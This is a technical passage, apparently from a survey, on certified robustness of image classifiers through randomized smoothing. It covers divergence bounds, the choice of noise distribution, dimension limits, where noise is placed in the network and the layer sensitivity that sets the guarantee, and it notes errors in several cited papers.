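| 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 3 | no bound | no bound | 0.96 |

The published inequality is still correct because it takes the smaller of the two expressions, but the second becomes smaller only at about ρ = 1.88, where the bound already allows a shift of 0.89. Wherever the guarantee is useful, the bound equals the first expression, which barely improves on Pinsker's inequality.

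A second expression is needed because Pinsker's inequality says nothing once the divergence reaches 2, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes. The usual remedy is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), which *On f-Divergences* (2018) describes as a counterpart to Pinsker's. It correctly gives 0 for identical distributions, but it is weaker than the published minimum at every positive ρ. A better replacement is a slight improvement of Vajda's bound that Gilardoni found and *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) records:

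KL ≥ −ln(1 − TV) − (1 − TV)·ln(1 + TV).

It has to be solved numerically for TV, but it gives 0 at ρ = 0 and lowers the limit at ρ = 2 from 0.91 to 0.87.

The published conversion doesn't depend on the order λ, so a higher order only loosens the bound. For the ordinary picture, the Kullback–Leibler value of 0.024 gives a total variation bound of 0.11, close to the true value of 0.10, while the value of 0.190 at order 10 gives a bound of 0.31.

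Higher orders are more useful for bounding the probability of one particular event. In their 2021 paper Pinot and colleagues recall that

μ(A) ≤ (e^(D_λ(μ ‖ ν)) · ν(A))^((λ−1)/λ).

In our example, the attack raises the probability of "dog" from 0.30 to 0.40. This bound gives 0.56 at order 2 and 0.401 at order 10. At order 1 the exponent is zero, so the bound is useless. The divergence also grows with the order λ, so a higher order isn't always better. Under Gaussian noise the divergence grows without limit, so an intermediate order is best.

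### Why later layers cannot weaken the bound

A bound on the noisy features is a bound on the labels because of the data-processing inequality. Let Z be the noisy features, with distribution μ after the attack and ν before it, and let g stand for all the layers after the noise. Write g(μ) and g(ν) for the resulting distributions of the output g(Z). Then

D_λ(g(μ) ‖ g(ν)) ≤ D_λ(μ ‖ ν).

For total variation, the proof used for differential privacy also works here, because every event about the output is also an event about Z. For Rényi divergence of order λ > 1, let L = p/q be the density ratio at Z. If the attacked features can take values that are impossible for the clean ones, the right-hand side is infinite and the bound holds trivially. Otherwise the proof has three steps.

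1. The probability of an output y after the attack is the total of p over all z with g(z) = y. Since p = L·q, the ratio of the two output probabilities at y is the average of L over those z, weighted by q. Call this average L̄(y).

2. Because λ > 1, the function t ↦ t^λ is convex, and Jensen's inequality applies: the λ-th power of an average is at most the average of the λ-th powers. So L̄(y)^λ is at most the average of L^λ over the same z.

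3. Averaging both sides over the clean distribution of outputs gives E_ν[L̄(g(Z))^λ] ≤ E_ν[L^λ]. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ − 1, which is positive, gives the inequality.

van Erven and Harremoës prove it for all orders from 0 to infinity, including the Kullback–Leibler and maximum divergences. The version in the 2019 paper covers only deterministic functions g, but theirs allows the later layers to be random too, provided that this randomness depends on the input only through Z. One can treat the extra random numbers as additional features. They have the same distribution before and after the attack, so they leave the ratio L unchanged, and the rest of the network is then an ordinary function of the enlarged set of features.

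If a final layer merges dog and fox into "not a cat", the clean probabilities for the ordinary picture become 0.60 for "cat" and 0.40 for "not a cat", and the attacked ones become 0.50 and 0.50. The Kullback–Leibler divergence falls from 0.024 to 0.020, because the merged label no longer shows that only "dog" gained probability. The total variation distance stays at 0.10, because merging doesn't change how much probability "cat" loses.

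Since the inequality holds for each x and τ separately, any triple (r, ρ, γ) that holds for the noisy features also holds for the labels. But the proved ρ is the same for every set of later layers, including the one that best preserves the difference between the two noisy feature distributions. A trained network's answers may shift far less than ρ, and this method of proof still gives the same bound.

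## How does the kind of noise set the bound?

Later layers cannot make two noisy distributions easier to tell apart, so the bound depends only on the noise and on the distance s that an attack moves the features just before the noise is added. The early layers determine how large s can get for a given input perturbation. If the noise is added directly to the image, s equals r. In either case, the bound comes from comparing the noise distribution with a copy of itself shifted by s.

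### Gaussian noise

Independent Gaussian noise with the same σ in every coordinate is distributed the same way in every direction, so we can rotate the axes to make the first one point along the shift. The other coordinates then have the same distribution before and after the attack, so we can ignore them. This leaves two normal densities on a line, q centred at 0 and p centred at s.

The Rényi divergence needs the integral of p^λ q^(1−λ). Its exponent is −1/(2σ²) times

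λ(z − s)² + (1 − λ)z² = z² − 2λsz + λs² = (z − λs)² − λ(λ − 1)s².

The term (z − λs)² belongs to a normal density centred at λs, which integrates to 1. The integral is therefore exp(λ(λ − 1)s²/(2σ²)), and taking the logarithm and dividing by λ − 1 gives

D_λ = λs²/(2σ²).

The introduction to the 2021 paper by Pinot and colleagues gives the bound as r²/(2σ), but the σ should be σ². The bound should depend only on r/σ, yet doubling both r and σ doubles the printed expression. At r = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, the printed expression gives 0.5, while the correct value at order 1 is 2.

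For total variation, the attacked density exceeds the clean one exactly where z lies beyond the midpoint s/2. That half-line has probability Φ(s/(2σ)) after the attack and 1 − Φ(s/(2σ)) before it, and no other event separates the two distributions better. Hence

TV = 2Φ(s/(2σ)) − 1.

When Gaussian noise is shifted by one standard deviation, the exact total variation distance is 0.38. The bound obtained from the Kullback–Leibler divergence is looser. The divergence for the same shift is 0.5, which the published conversion turns into a total variation bound of 0.49. At two standard deviations, the exact distance is 0.68 and the converted bound is 0.91.

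If the noise has a general covariance matrix Σ, then hᵀΣ⁻¹h replaces s²/σ², where h is the shift vector. The attacker does best by pushing in the direction where the noise is weakest. Pinot and colleagues therefore bound the divergence by λs²/(2v), where v is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the noise variance in that direction. For example, if the noise on two features has standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1, a shift of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.02λ in the first feature and 0.5λ in the second. For a fixed total variance, v is largest when every direction gets an equal share, so uneven noise helps only if the attacker can move some features more easily than others.

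### Laplace noise

The triangle inequality has already shown that moving Laplace noise by s in the 1-norm changes its density by a factor of at most e^(s/b) at every point. The maximum divergence is therefore at most s/b. Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, so

D_λ ≤ s/b for every λ.

At low orders the Laplace bound is far from tight. Li and colleagues give the divergence at each order:

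D_λ = 1/(λ − 1) · ln[ λ/(2λ − 1) · e^((λ−1)s/b) + (λ − 1)/(2λ − 1) · e^(−λs/b) ].

The formula comes from splitting the integral at the two centres and adding up the parts to the left, between and to the right. It is exact when the whole shift falls on one coordinate. When the shift is spread out, the divergences of the separate coordinates add up. Because the formula is a convex function of s that is zero at s = 0, this sum cannot exceed the formula's value for the full 1-norm, so the formula is still a valid upper bound.

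At order 1, the Rényi divergence is s/b + e^(−s/b) − 1, or about s²/(2b²) for small shifts. When s = 0.1b, it is about 0.0048, roughly a twentieth of the general bound of 0.1.

### The exponential-family theorem

Pinot and colleagues wanted one result for a whole class of noises. Suppose the noise has density

exp(⟨θ, t(z)⟩ + k(z) − u(θ)),

where θ is a fixed parameter, t(z) is the statistic that θ multiplies, k(z) is a carrier term that does not involve θ, and u(θ) makes the density integrate to 1. The exponential family consists of the distributions that have this form. A non-decreasing function ω_t is a modulus of continuity for t if moving z by s never changes t(z) by more than ω_t(s), wherever z is. If t and k both have one, the theorem states that for every order λ

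D_λ ≤ ‖θ‖₂ · ω_t(s) + ω_k(s).

The proof bounds D_λ above by the maximum divergence, which is the largest difference between the two log-densities over all z. The constant u(θ) cancels in that difference. The t terms contribute at most ‖θ‖₂ · ω_t(s), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the k terms add at most ω_k(s).

The Laplace bound follows from setting θ = −1/b, t(z) = ‖z‖₁ and k = 0. Moving z by s in the 1-norm changes ‖z‖₁ by at most s, so ω_t(s) = s and the theorem gives s/b. But the result depends on how one writes the density, even for the same noise. With a separate statistic |z_i| for each of n coordinates, θ becomes a vector of n entries equal to −1/b. Its length is √n/b, so the theorem gives √n · s/b, which is 55 times looser for a CIFAR-10 image.

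Gaussian noise also belongs to the exponential family, but its statistic contains z². A move of 0.1 changes z² by 0.21 at z = 1 and by 20.01 at z = 100, so the statistic has no modulus of continuity. Choosing a different statistic would not fix the proof, because the proof relies on the maximum divergence, which is infinite for Gaussian noise. The theorem therefore has a second part for the Gaussian, where a separate calculation gives the bound λs²/(2v).

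### Noise with an edge

The experiments by Pinot and colleagues also include exponential noise, which has density e^(−z/b)/b for z ≥ 0 and zero density below 0. The theorem doesn't cover this noise, because the carrier term k(z) has to drop to minus infinity below 0, and a function with such a drop has no modulus of continuity. Without that drop, the statistic t(z) = z and the parameter θ = −1/b would again give the bound s/b.

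The failure is not just a gap in the proof. If the attack lowers a feature by s, the attacked noisy feature can fall in a strip of width s where the clean one never falls. The density ratio is infinite in that strip, which makes the Rényi divergence infinite at every order of 1 or more. If the attack raises the feature, the divergence of the attacked distribution from the clean one is exactly s/b, but a guarantee has to cover both directions.

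The measured accuracies show no problem with exponential noise. On CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, networks with exponential noise of standard deviation 0.5 labelled 67% of clean images correctly, compared with 55% for Gaussian and 57% for Laplace noise. Under a 50-step 2-norm attack, accuracy was 44% with exponential noise, 34% with Gaussian and 35% with Laplace. The paper's plots of guaranteed accuracy cover only Gaussian and Laplace noise.

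Uniform noise on the interval from −a to a has the same defect at both ends. The divergence is infinite because some outcomes are possible for only one of the two inputs, original or attacked, however rare those outcomes are. Total variation distance takes their probability into account. A shift of s in one coordinate moves a fraction s/(2a) of the uniform distribution past its old edge, so the total variation distance is s/(2a). For exponential noise, it is 1 − e^(−s/b).

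The next table compares the four kinds of noise at equal standard deviation σ, for a shift with 2-norm 0.5σ. The first four columns of numbers are for a shift entirely on one coordinate, and the last is for a shift spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The divergences are for the worse direction of attack.

| Noise | Order 1 | Order 10 | Maximum divergence | Total variation, one coordinate | Total variation, spread evenly |
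|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.125 | 1.25 | ∞ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Laplace | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Uniform | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0.14 | 0.9997 |
| Exponential | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0.39 | above 0.9999 |

Uniform noise has the smallest total variation for the concentrated shift. For the spread-out shift it gives almost no protection.

### Matching the noise to the norm

The difference between the last two columns comes from the 1-norm. Spreading a shift over 3,072 coordinates while keeping its 2-norm fixed multiplies its 1-norm by 55. Under uniform noise each coordinate separately risks crossing an edge, and the risks accumulate:

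TV = 1 − ∏(1 − |h_i|/(2a)) ≤ s/(2a), with s now the 1-norm of the shift.

Uniform noise therefore works well against an attacker with a 1-norm budget, who gains nothing by spreading the change across many coordinates, but very poorly against an attacker with a 2-norm budget.

The bound for Laplace noise, s/b, also uses the 1-norm. For the spread-out shift in the table, this bound is 39, which is too large to guarantee anything, but the actual Kullback–Leibler divergence is only 0.25, twice the Gaussian value. Laplace noise therefore works tolerably well against 2-norm attacks, although we cannot show this using the maximum divergence.

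The early certificates against 1-norm attacks used Laplace noise. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, found that uniform noise does better. They trained networks at a range of noise levels and recorded the best certified accuracy at each radius. On ImageNet at a 1-norm radius of 0.5, the best certified accuracy was 55% with uniform noise and 48% with Laplace noise. At a radius of 4, it was 25% with uniform noise and 14% with Laplace noise on ImageNet, and 18% and 3% on CIFAR-10.

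Uniform noise's advantage doesn't hold for every prediction at a fixed σ. If the top label has probability 0.9, their formulas give a certified 1-norm radius of 1.39σ for uniform noise, 1.28σ for Gaussian and 1.14σ for Laplace. At 0.99 the order reverses, and the radii are 1.70σ for uniform, 2.33σ for Gaussian and 2.77σ for Laplace. Uniform noise cannot certify a radius above a = 1.73σ, because a larger shift could move more than half of a coordinate's noise onto values where the label has no support. Adding more noise raises this limit, and the experiments suggest that this is usually worth doing.

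A geometric argument explains why the cube suits the 1-norm. Take noise that is uniform over some shape of volume 1. For a small shift, the total variation distance equals the volume that the shift pushes outside the original shape, which is the length of the shift times the area of the shape's shadow in that direction. The best shape keeps this product small for the worst shift that the attacker can afford. In two dimensions one can work it out by hand for shapes of area 1 and small attacks of size r:

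| Shape of the noise | 1-norm attack | 2-norm attack | Infinity-norm attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with sides along the axes | 1.00r | 1.41r | 2.00r |
| Disc | 1.13r | 1.13r | 1.60r |
| Square standing on a corner | 1.41r | 1.41r | 1.41r |

The upright square is the best noise shape against 1-norm attacks, the disc against 2-norm attacks and the tilted square against infinity-norm attacks. The best noise has the same shape as the set of allowed attacks only for the 2-norm. The set of 1-norm attacks is a tilted square, and the set of infinity-norm attacks is an upright one.

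Yang and colleagues prove the general version. The optimal shapes are Wulff crystals, which physicists have studied since 1901 as the shapes that minimise a crystal's surface energy. For the 1-norm, the crystal is a cube in any dimension, and for the 2-norm it is a ball. For the infinity-norm, it is a rhombic dodecahedron in three dimensions and a very complicated polytope that is hard to sample from in higher dimensions. The theorem also covers non-uniform noise if "shape" means the contours of the density, but it applies only to inputs whose top label has a probability barely above ½. In the 2-norm experiments, the other noises with spherical contours performed about as well as the Gaussian but did not beat it.

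### What goes wrong with the infinity-norm

An attacker who can change every value by r can produce a shift with 2-norm r√d, where d is the number of values in the image. Under Gaussian noise, the total variation distance is then 2Φ(r√d/(2σ)) − 1, so σ has to grow like √d to keep the same guarantee. With pixel values scaled to [0,1] and r = 8/255, the 2-norm can reach 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values. To hold the total variation distance to 0.2, σ would have to be 3.4 for CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. The networks of Pinot and colleagues fell from 95% to 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25.

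A short calculation shows that no other noise can avoid the factor of √d if the guarantee has to hold for every possible set of later layers.

1. Let the noise have average variance σ² per coordinate, with any shape and any correlations. Choose a pattern of signs v, one +1 or −1 per coordinate, and add up the noise with those signs. Averaged over all patterns, this sum has variance dσ², so at least one pattern has variance dσ² or less.

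2. The attacker adds r times that pattern to the image, which is an infinity-norm attack of size r. It moves the signed sum by rd, while the standard deviation of the sum is at most σ√d.

3. A test that puts a threshold halfway between the two means errs with probability at most 1/(1 + r²d/(4σ²)) in each case, by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. The total variation distance is therefore at least 1 − 2/(1 + r²d/(4σ²)).

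With σ = 0.25 and an attack of 8 steps on CIFAR-10, this is at least 0.85 for every possible additive noise.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove a stronger result that also covers the norms between 2 and infinity. In the p-norm, which takes the p-th root of the summed p-th powers, the noise variance must grow at least like d^(1−2/p) · r² in 99% of the pixels. The exponent of d is 0 at p = 2, ½ at p = 4 and 1 for the infinity-norm. They conclude that as images get larger, the noise will eventually obscure the useful information.

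*Towards Assessment of Randomized Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020), another version of the paper by Zheng and colleagues, compares known noises with the minimum, measuring each by the expected size of its largest coordinate. Ignoring constants, Gaussian noise needs at most about √(ln d) times the minimum for both the 2-norm and the infinity-norm, and √(ln d) is only 2.8 for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for ImageNet. Noise with density proportional to e^(−‖z‖∞/c), for some scale c, exceeds the minimum by a factor of order √d, although it looks like the natural counterpart of the Gaussian for infinity-norm attacks. (The paper calls it the Exponential mechanism, but it is unrelated to the one-sided exponential noise above.) Its contours are cubes, and according to Yang and colleagues, noises with cubic contours match uniform noise against 1-norm attacks.

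In its experiments, Gaussian noise certified between 40% and 60% of images at an infinity-norm radius of 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0011 on ImageNet, or 1.5 steps and 0.3 of a step out of 255. The cubical noise reached 0.00015 on CIFAR-10 and 0.000007 on ImageNet.

### How strong are the impossibility results?

Yang and colleagues object that Blum and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues prove only that the noise must be large, which does not by itself show that the classifier must be bad. They add that Zheng and colleagues use a non-standard notion of robustness. They describe a third paper from the same year, by Kumar and colleagues, as showing, only for certain classes of noise, that the guarantee weakens as dimension grows.

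Their own theorem adds an accuracy condition, which requires any two inputs at distance 1 or more to remain distinguishable, to some fixed degree, after the noise. Under this condition, the radius certifiable from the label probabilities of a moderately confident prediction is at most a constant times d^(−1/2) in the infinity-norm, and at most a constant independent of d in the 1-norm and 2-norm. Gaussian noise achieves these rates, so no other noise can improve on its dependence on dimension. The theorem also allows the noise distribution to vary from one input to the next. The proof treats the noise as a map from images to probability distributions. A useful map would have to preserve distances fairly well, and the cotype, a classical invariant of normed spaces, limits how well any map can do so when distances between distributions are measured in total variation.

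For photographs, the accuracy condition is stricter than Yang and colleagues suggest when they call it very mild. Two images that differ in one colour value, which is 0 in one image and 1 in the other, are at distance 1 in the infinity-norm, but a classifier doesn't need to tell them apart. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 3.4 on CIFAR-10, the total variation distance between them is 0.12. For two images that differ by 0.25 in every value it is 0.96, so coarse differences survive noise that hides fine ones. The theorem rules out large certificates for schemes that preserve every detail. Whether natural image classes need that much detail is an empirical question, but the tiny radii measured so far suggest that present networks cannot work with so much noise.

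Later work has looked for ways around the limit. Yang and colleagues suggest using more information than the label probabilities under a single noise distribution. An early method of this kind computed many further statistics of the network's behaviour but was about 100 times slower. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses less computation and tightens the certificate with label probabilities from a second noise distribution. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead adds the noise in a low-dimensional space, which excludes directions that carry little information about the data but that an attacker could exploit. According to that paper, noise that varies with the input, or is stronger in some directions than others, still suffers from high dimension.

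Some of this later literature also describes a curse of dimensionality for the 2-norm. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a bound from 2021 that holds for every continuous noise distribution symmetric about the origin. Under this bound, the certified 2-norm radius is less than 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a share of the noise roughly equal to the top label's probability. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the limit is about 5σ whatever the dimension d, because the noise has a typical length of σ√d, which cancels the factor 1/√d.

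## How does the place of the noise in the network change the guarantee?

Noise can enter a network at any layer. The network then has the form h(g(x) + Z), where g is the layers before the noise, Z is the noise and h is the layers after it. If the noise is added to the image, g leaves x unchanged. When it is added deeper in the network, the guarantee depends on how far a perturbation of size r in the image can move the features g(x).

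### From a perturbed image to shifted features

The sensitivity Δ of g is the largest ratio between a change in the features and the change in the image that causes it. Mathematicians call it the Lipschitz constant of g. For a perturbation τ of size at most r, the definition gives

s = ‖g(x + τ) − g(x)‖ ≤ Δ‖τ‖ ≤ Δr.

Every bound for a shift of size s grows with s, so it stays valid when s is replaced by its upper limit, Δr. Gaussian noise gives D_λ ≤ λΔ²r²/(2σ²) and TV ≤ 2Φ(Δr/(2σ)) − 1, and Laplace noise gives D_λ ≤ Δr/b. These bounds hold for the noisy features and, by post-processing, for the output of h, regardless of its depth or weights. This completes the argument for the network theorem that Pinot and colleagues proved in 2019. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, Gaussian noise on the image limits the total variation distance to about 0.08. Adding the same noise after layers with Δ = 2 raises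 the limit to about 0.16.

The theorem uses a slightly different sensitivity, namely the largest change in the features that any perturbation of size r can cause. This is never larger than Δr and can be much smaller. A layer that multiplies a pixel by 10 and cuts the result off at 0 and 1 has Δ = 10, so Δr is 5 at r = 0.5, but its output can't move by more than 1. (The printed theorem places the second norm on the network's output space. It belongs on the features where the noise enters, which is where the proof uses it.)

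Certificates for the smoothed classifier change in the same way. If the smoothed version of h keeps its label for every shift of the features up to R, the whole network keeps its label for every perturbation of the image up to R/Δ. For label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius changes from 1.28σ to 1.28σ/Δ.

### Computing the sensitivity

The sensitivity depends on two norms, one for the attack and one for the features. Δ(p→q) is the sensitivity when the attack has a p-norm budget and the noise needs a q-norm bound. Gaussian noise needs q = 2 and Laplace noise needs q = 1. When the noise is added directly to the image, Δ(1→1) = Δ(2→2) = 1.

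A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the layer's sensitivity is a norm of W. The table shows the calculation for a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5).

| Attack | Noise | Sensitivity | How to find it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | Laplace | Δ(1→1) | largest 1-norm of a column | 7 |
| 1-norm | Gaussian | Δ(1→2) | largest 2-norm of a column | 5 |
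| 2-norm | Gaussian | Δ(2→2) | largest singular value | 6.71 |
| 2-norm | Laplace | Δ(2→1) | search over sign patterns | 8.60 |
| Infinity-norm | Gaussian | Δ(∞→2) | search over sign patterns | 9.49 |
| Infinity-norm | Laplace | Δ(∞→1) | search over sign patterns | 12 |

For 1-norm attacks, it is enough to check each column of W, because the attacker can do no better than use the whole budget on one input, which moves the features along one column. An attacker with an infinity-norm budget does best by moving every input the full amount up or down, so the search has to try every combination of these moves. There are four combinations for two inputs and 2^3072 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs.

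Lecuyer and colleagues therefore replace the infinity-norm sensitivities with upper bounds that are easy to compute. For n inputs and m outputs, the first bound is √n times the largest singular value, and the second is √m times the largest 1-norm of a row. They offer both for Gaussian and Laplace noise, but the bounds hold only for Gaussian noise. In the example, the first bound is 9.49, which equals Δ(∞→2) but is smaller than Δ(∞→1), which is 12. Multiplying each bound by another √m makes it valid for Laplace noise.

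A convolution slides one small filter over the whole image. It is linear, so it can be written as a matrix, and each column holds the filter weights applied to a single input value. For example, if the filter averages each 3 × 3 block of a grey image, changing one pixel by 1 changes nine outputs by 1/9 each, so Δ(1→1) = 1 and Δ(1→2) = 1/3. But Δ(2→2) is essentially 1, because averaging doesn't reduce a change that raises every pixel equally.

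The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It never moves two numbers further apart, so its sensitivity is 1 when changes in its input and output are measured in the same norm. Lecuyer and colleagues give the value 1 for every choice of input p-norm and output q-norm from the 1-, 2- and infinity-norms, but this value is too low when q is smaller than p. For example, if two positive features both rise by 1, the change has infinity-norm 1 before the ReLU and 1-norm 2 after it. Their conclusion for a linear layer followed by a ReLU is still correct, because the linear layer's sensitivity can be measured from the p-norm to the q-norm, and the ReLU's sensitivity is 1 when the q-norm is used for both its input and output.

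### Why the bounds loosen with depth

The product of the sensitivities of consecutive layers is an upper bound on their combined sensitivity. It is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most is also the one that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies two features by 1 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. Each layer has sensitivity 1, so the product is 1, but together they multiply both features by 0.1. The product bound therefore makes the certified radius ten times too small after these two layers, and a hundred times too small if the pair occurs twice.

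Adding noise limits the combined sensitivity of all the layers after it, however many there are. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with limited sensitivity, gives the bound for Gaussian noise. If f(u) is a score between 0 and 1, averaged over Gaussian noise centred at u, then Φ⁻¹(f(u)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit change in u, measured in the 2-norm, whatever network produced the score. All the layers after the noise therefore count as a single layer with sensitivity 1/σ. Twenty layers with sensitivity 2 each would have a product of about a million, but smoothing them with σ = 0.25 reduces this to 4. If the layers before the noise have sensitivity Δ = 1, an attack of size 0.1 can lower Φ⁻¹(f(u)) by at most 0.4, so a label probability of 0.90 can fall no lower than 0.81.

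### When a layer before the noise changes nothing

Noise after an invertible linear layer is equivalent to noise on the image with a different shape, because

Wx + Z = W(x + W⁻¹Z).

If W is a rotation and Z is Gaussian with the same σ in every direction, then W⁻¹Z has the same distribution as Z. Moving the noise from the image to the output of such a layer therefore changes neither the guarantee nor the information that reaches h.

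Now let W = diag(1, 0.1), which leaves the first input unchanged and shrinks the second to a tenth. The equivalent image noise has standard deviation σ in the first direction and 10σ in the second. With σ = 0.25, an attack of size 0.5 gives a total variation distance of 0.68 along the first direction and 0.08 along the second. The theorem uses Δ = 1 for both, so its bound for an attack of this size is 0.68 in every direction. For label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified 2-norm radius is 0.32, although the second input alone could change by up to 3.2 without altering the predicted label.

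With this extra protection, the network can hardly use the second input any more. A difference of 0.5 between two classes is twice the standard deviation of the noise in the first direction but only a fifth of it in the second. Such a layer is worth having only if the weakly transmitted directions contain little information about the class.

### PixelDP's four placements

Lecuyer and colleagues consider four places to add the noise. The simplest is the image, where the sensitivity is 1 and the network needs no other change.

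The second place for the noise is after the first layer, which in image networks is usually a convolution. The CIFAR-10 networks used this placement, with Δ kept at or below 1. Accuracy on clean images fell from 95.5% to 87.0% for a network built for 2-norm attacks of size 0.1, which requires σ of about 0.25, and to 70.9% for one built for attacks of size 0.3.

For 1-norm attacks, the noise can be Laplace with Δ(1→1) = 1 or Gaussian with Δ(1→2) = 1. At a target size of 0.1, Laplace noise worked better, with a clean accuracy of 90.5% against 88.9% and a certified accuracy of 73% against 65.4% at radius 0.19. At a target size of 0.3, Gaussian noise was better by about 1.5 percentage points. The two constraints also allow different weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise. In a column of 100 equal entries, each entry can be as large as 0.1 under the 2-norm constraint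 but only 0.01 under the 1-norm constraint.

The noise can be placed deeper in the network, but this requires the product bound. Lecuyer and colleagues found that the bounds grew looser with each layer, and they did not see how to include batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics of the training data. They generally advise putting the noise early, where the sensitivity is easy to bound. Batch normalisation is less of an obstacle at prediction time than they suggest, at least if the network uses stored statistics, because it then multiplies each feature by a fixed number. Its sensitivity is the largest of these numbers in absolute value.

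The fourth option is to put the noise in a separate auto-encoder, a small network trained to reproduce its own input, and pass its output to an ordinary classifier. Only the auto-encoder's layers before the noise count towards Δ. Lecuyer and colleagues added noise after the first of the auto-encoder's three convolutions and attached the result to Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. They trained the classifier for another 20,000 steps while keeping the auto-encoder fixed. Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3% for a target attack size of 0.1. This placement made ImageNet practical because they could train a small auto-encoder and reuse a large classifier.

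### What breaks the guarantee

A skip connection carries the output of one layer past several others and adds it back later. The guarantee still holds if the connection lies wholly before or wholly after the noise. If it goes around the noise, h receives clean features along with noisy ones and its output can depend only on the clean ones, so the theorem gives no bound. Adding the noise after the connection rejoins fixes this. The block x + F(x) is then part of g, and its sensitivity is at most 1 plus that of F.

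Some networks first standardise each image by subtracting its mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. The division multiplies a small change by about 4 when the standard deviation is 0.25, and by about 20 when it is 0.05. The factor grows without limit as an image approaches uniform grey, so no finite Δ covers every input. Lecuyer and colleagues removed this step from their networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house-number images. Removing it also raised the accuracy of the undefended versions.

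Training can also invalidate a guarantee. If the weights before the noise grow tenfold and the next layer's weights shrink to a tenth, the network computes the same function on clean images, but the noise has only a tenth of the effect. This lowers the training loss, so gradient descent tends to increase Δ unless something prevents it. The theorem remains true for the new Δ, but a certificate computed with the old value is false. If Δ has grown tenfold, a claimed radius of 0.32 should be 0.032.

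Lecuyer and colleagues prevent this by normalising the columns or rows of W when the sensitivity is a column or row norm. For Δ(2→2), they apply a projection after each gradient step that pushes the singular values towards 1. In the earlier example, the projection would move diag(1, 0.1) towards diag(1, 1) and even out the protection, whereas dividing by the largest singular value would leave the matrix unchanged. The layers after the noise need no constraint.

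An early way to control a convolution's sensitivity was to flatten its filter into a small matrix and make that matrix orthogonal. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) points out that this does not make the convolution itself orthogonal. For a k × k filter applied at every position, the convolution's sensitivity can be up to k times that of the flattened matrix. A 3 × 3 averaging filter reaches this limit, since its flattened row of nine weights has length 1/3 while the convolution has sensitivity 1. Projecting the flattened matrix therefore gives a valid bound only after a further division by k.

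### A noise level means nothing without Δ

Multiplying g and σ by the same positive number c changes the noisy features to c(g(x) + Z), and h can undo this by dividing by c. Accuracy, Δr/σ and every guarantee then stay the same, even if the reported noise level is a hundred times higher.

Pinot and colleagues moved the noise from the image to the first activation of their CIFAR-10 networks and concluded that they could add more of it with little loss of accuracy. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1.55, accuracy was 90.0%. The result is hard to interpret because they describe no constraint on the weights before the noise and report no value for Δ, the most that those weights can amplify a change to the image. An attack of size 0.5 could shift the answers by at most 0.13 in total variation if Δ were 1, and by at most 0.89 if Δ were 10.

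Their other results give a reason for doubt. The table pairs networks of similar accuracy.

| Noise | Standard deviation on the image | Accuracy | Standard deviation at the first activation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.32 | 87.6% | 2.00 | 88.6% |
| Laplace | 0.32 | 89.1% | 0.30 | 88.9% |

The Gaussian networks tolerated about six times as much noise at the first activation as on the image, but the Laplace networks tolerated no more there than on the image. A better location for the noise should have helped both, so perhaps the Gaussian networks learned larger weights before the noise. If their Δ was above 6.25, the network with noise of 2.00 at the first activation has a weaker guarantee than the one with noise of 0.32 on the image.

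The attacks in the experiment show no clear advantage either. Under a 20-step infinity-norm attack, the network with noise of 1.55 classified 52.6% of images correctly, compared with 56.6% for the network with Gaussian noise of 0.32 on the image.

### What a bounded first part has gained since

Zeng and colleagues made the first part of the network nearly distance-preserving by using orthogonal convolutions and an activation that sorts small groups of features instead of cutting off negative values. Sorting can bring two inputs closer, since (1, 2) and (2, 1) give the same result, but it never moves them farther apart. With Δ = 1, a radius certified at the noisy features holds unchanged for the image.

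The main gain is speed, because the network computes g(x) only once per image and repeats only h for each draw of noise. By their count, a certificate usually needs over 100,000 draws per image. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, with a growing share of the network's 18 layers made orthogonal and placed before the noise.

| Orthogonal layers | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Average certified radius | Seconds per image |
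|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (noise on the image) | 93.2% | 80.8% | 0.472 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 93.2% | 80.2% | 0.478 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 91.3% | 79.7% | 0.475 | 10.4 |
| 9 | 86.9% | 77.6% | 0.444 | 7.9 |
| 13 | 79.4% | 71.3% | 0.387 | 6.1 |

When only the first convolution is made orthogonal, the results barely differ from those with noise on the image, as expected from the rotation argument. The later losses probably come more from the orthogonal layers than from the position of the noise, since accuracy falls just as clearly without noise. On ImageNet, certification time fell from 100 to 48 seconds per image, and the average certified radius fell from 0.654 to 0.532.

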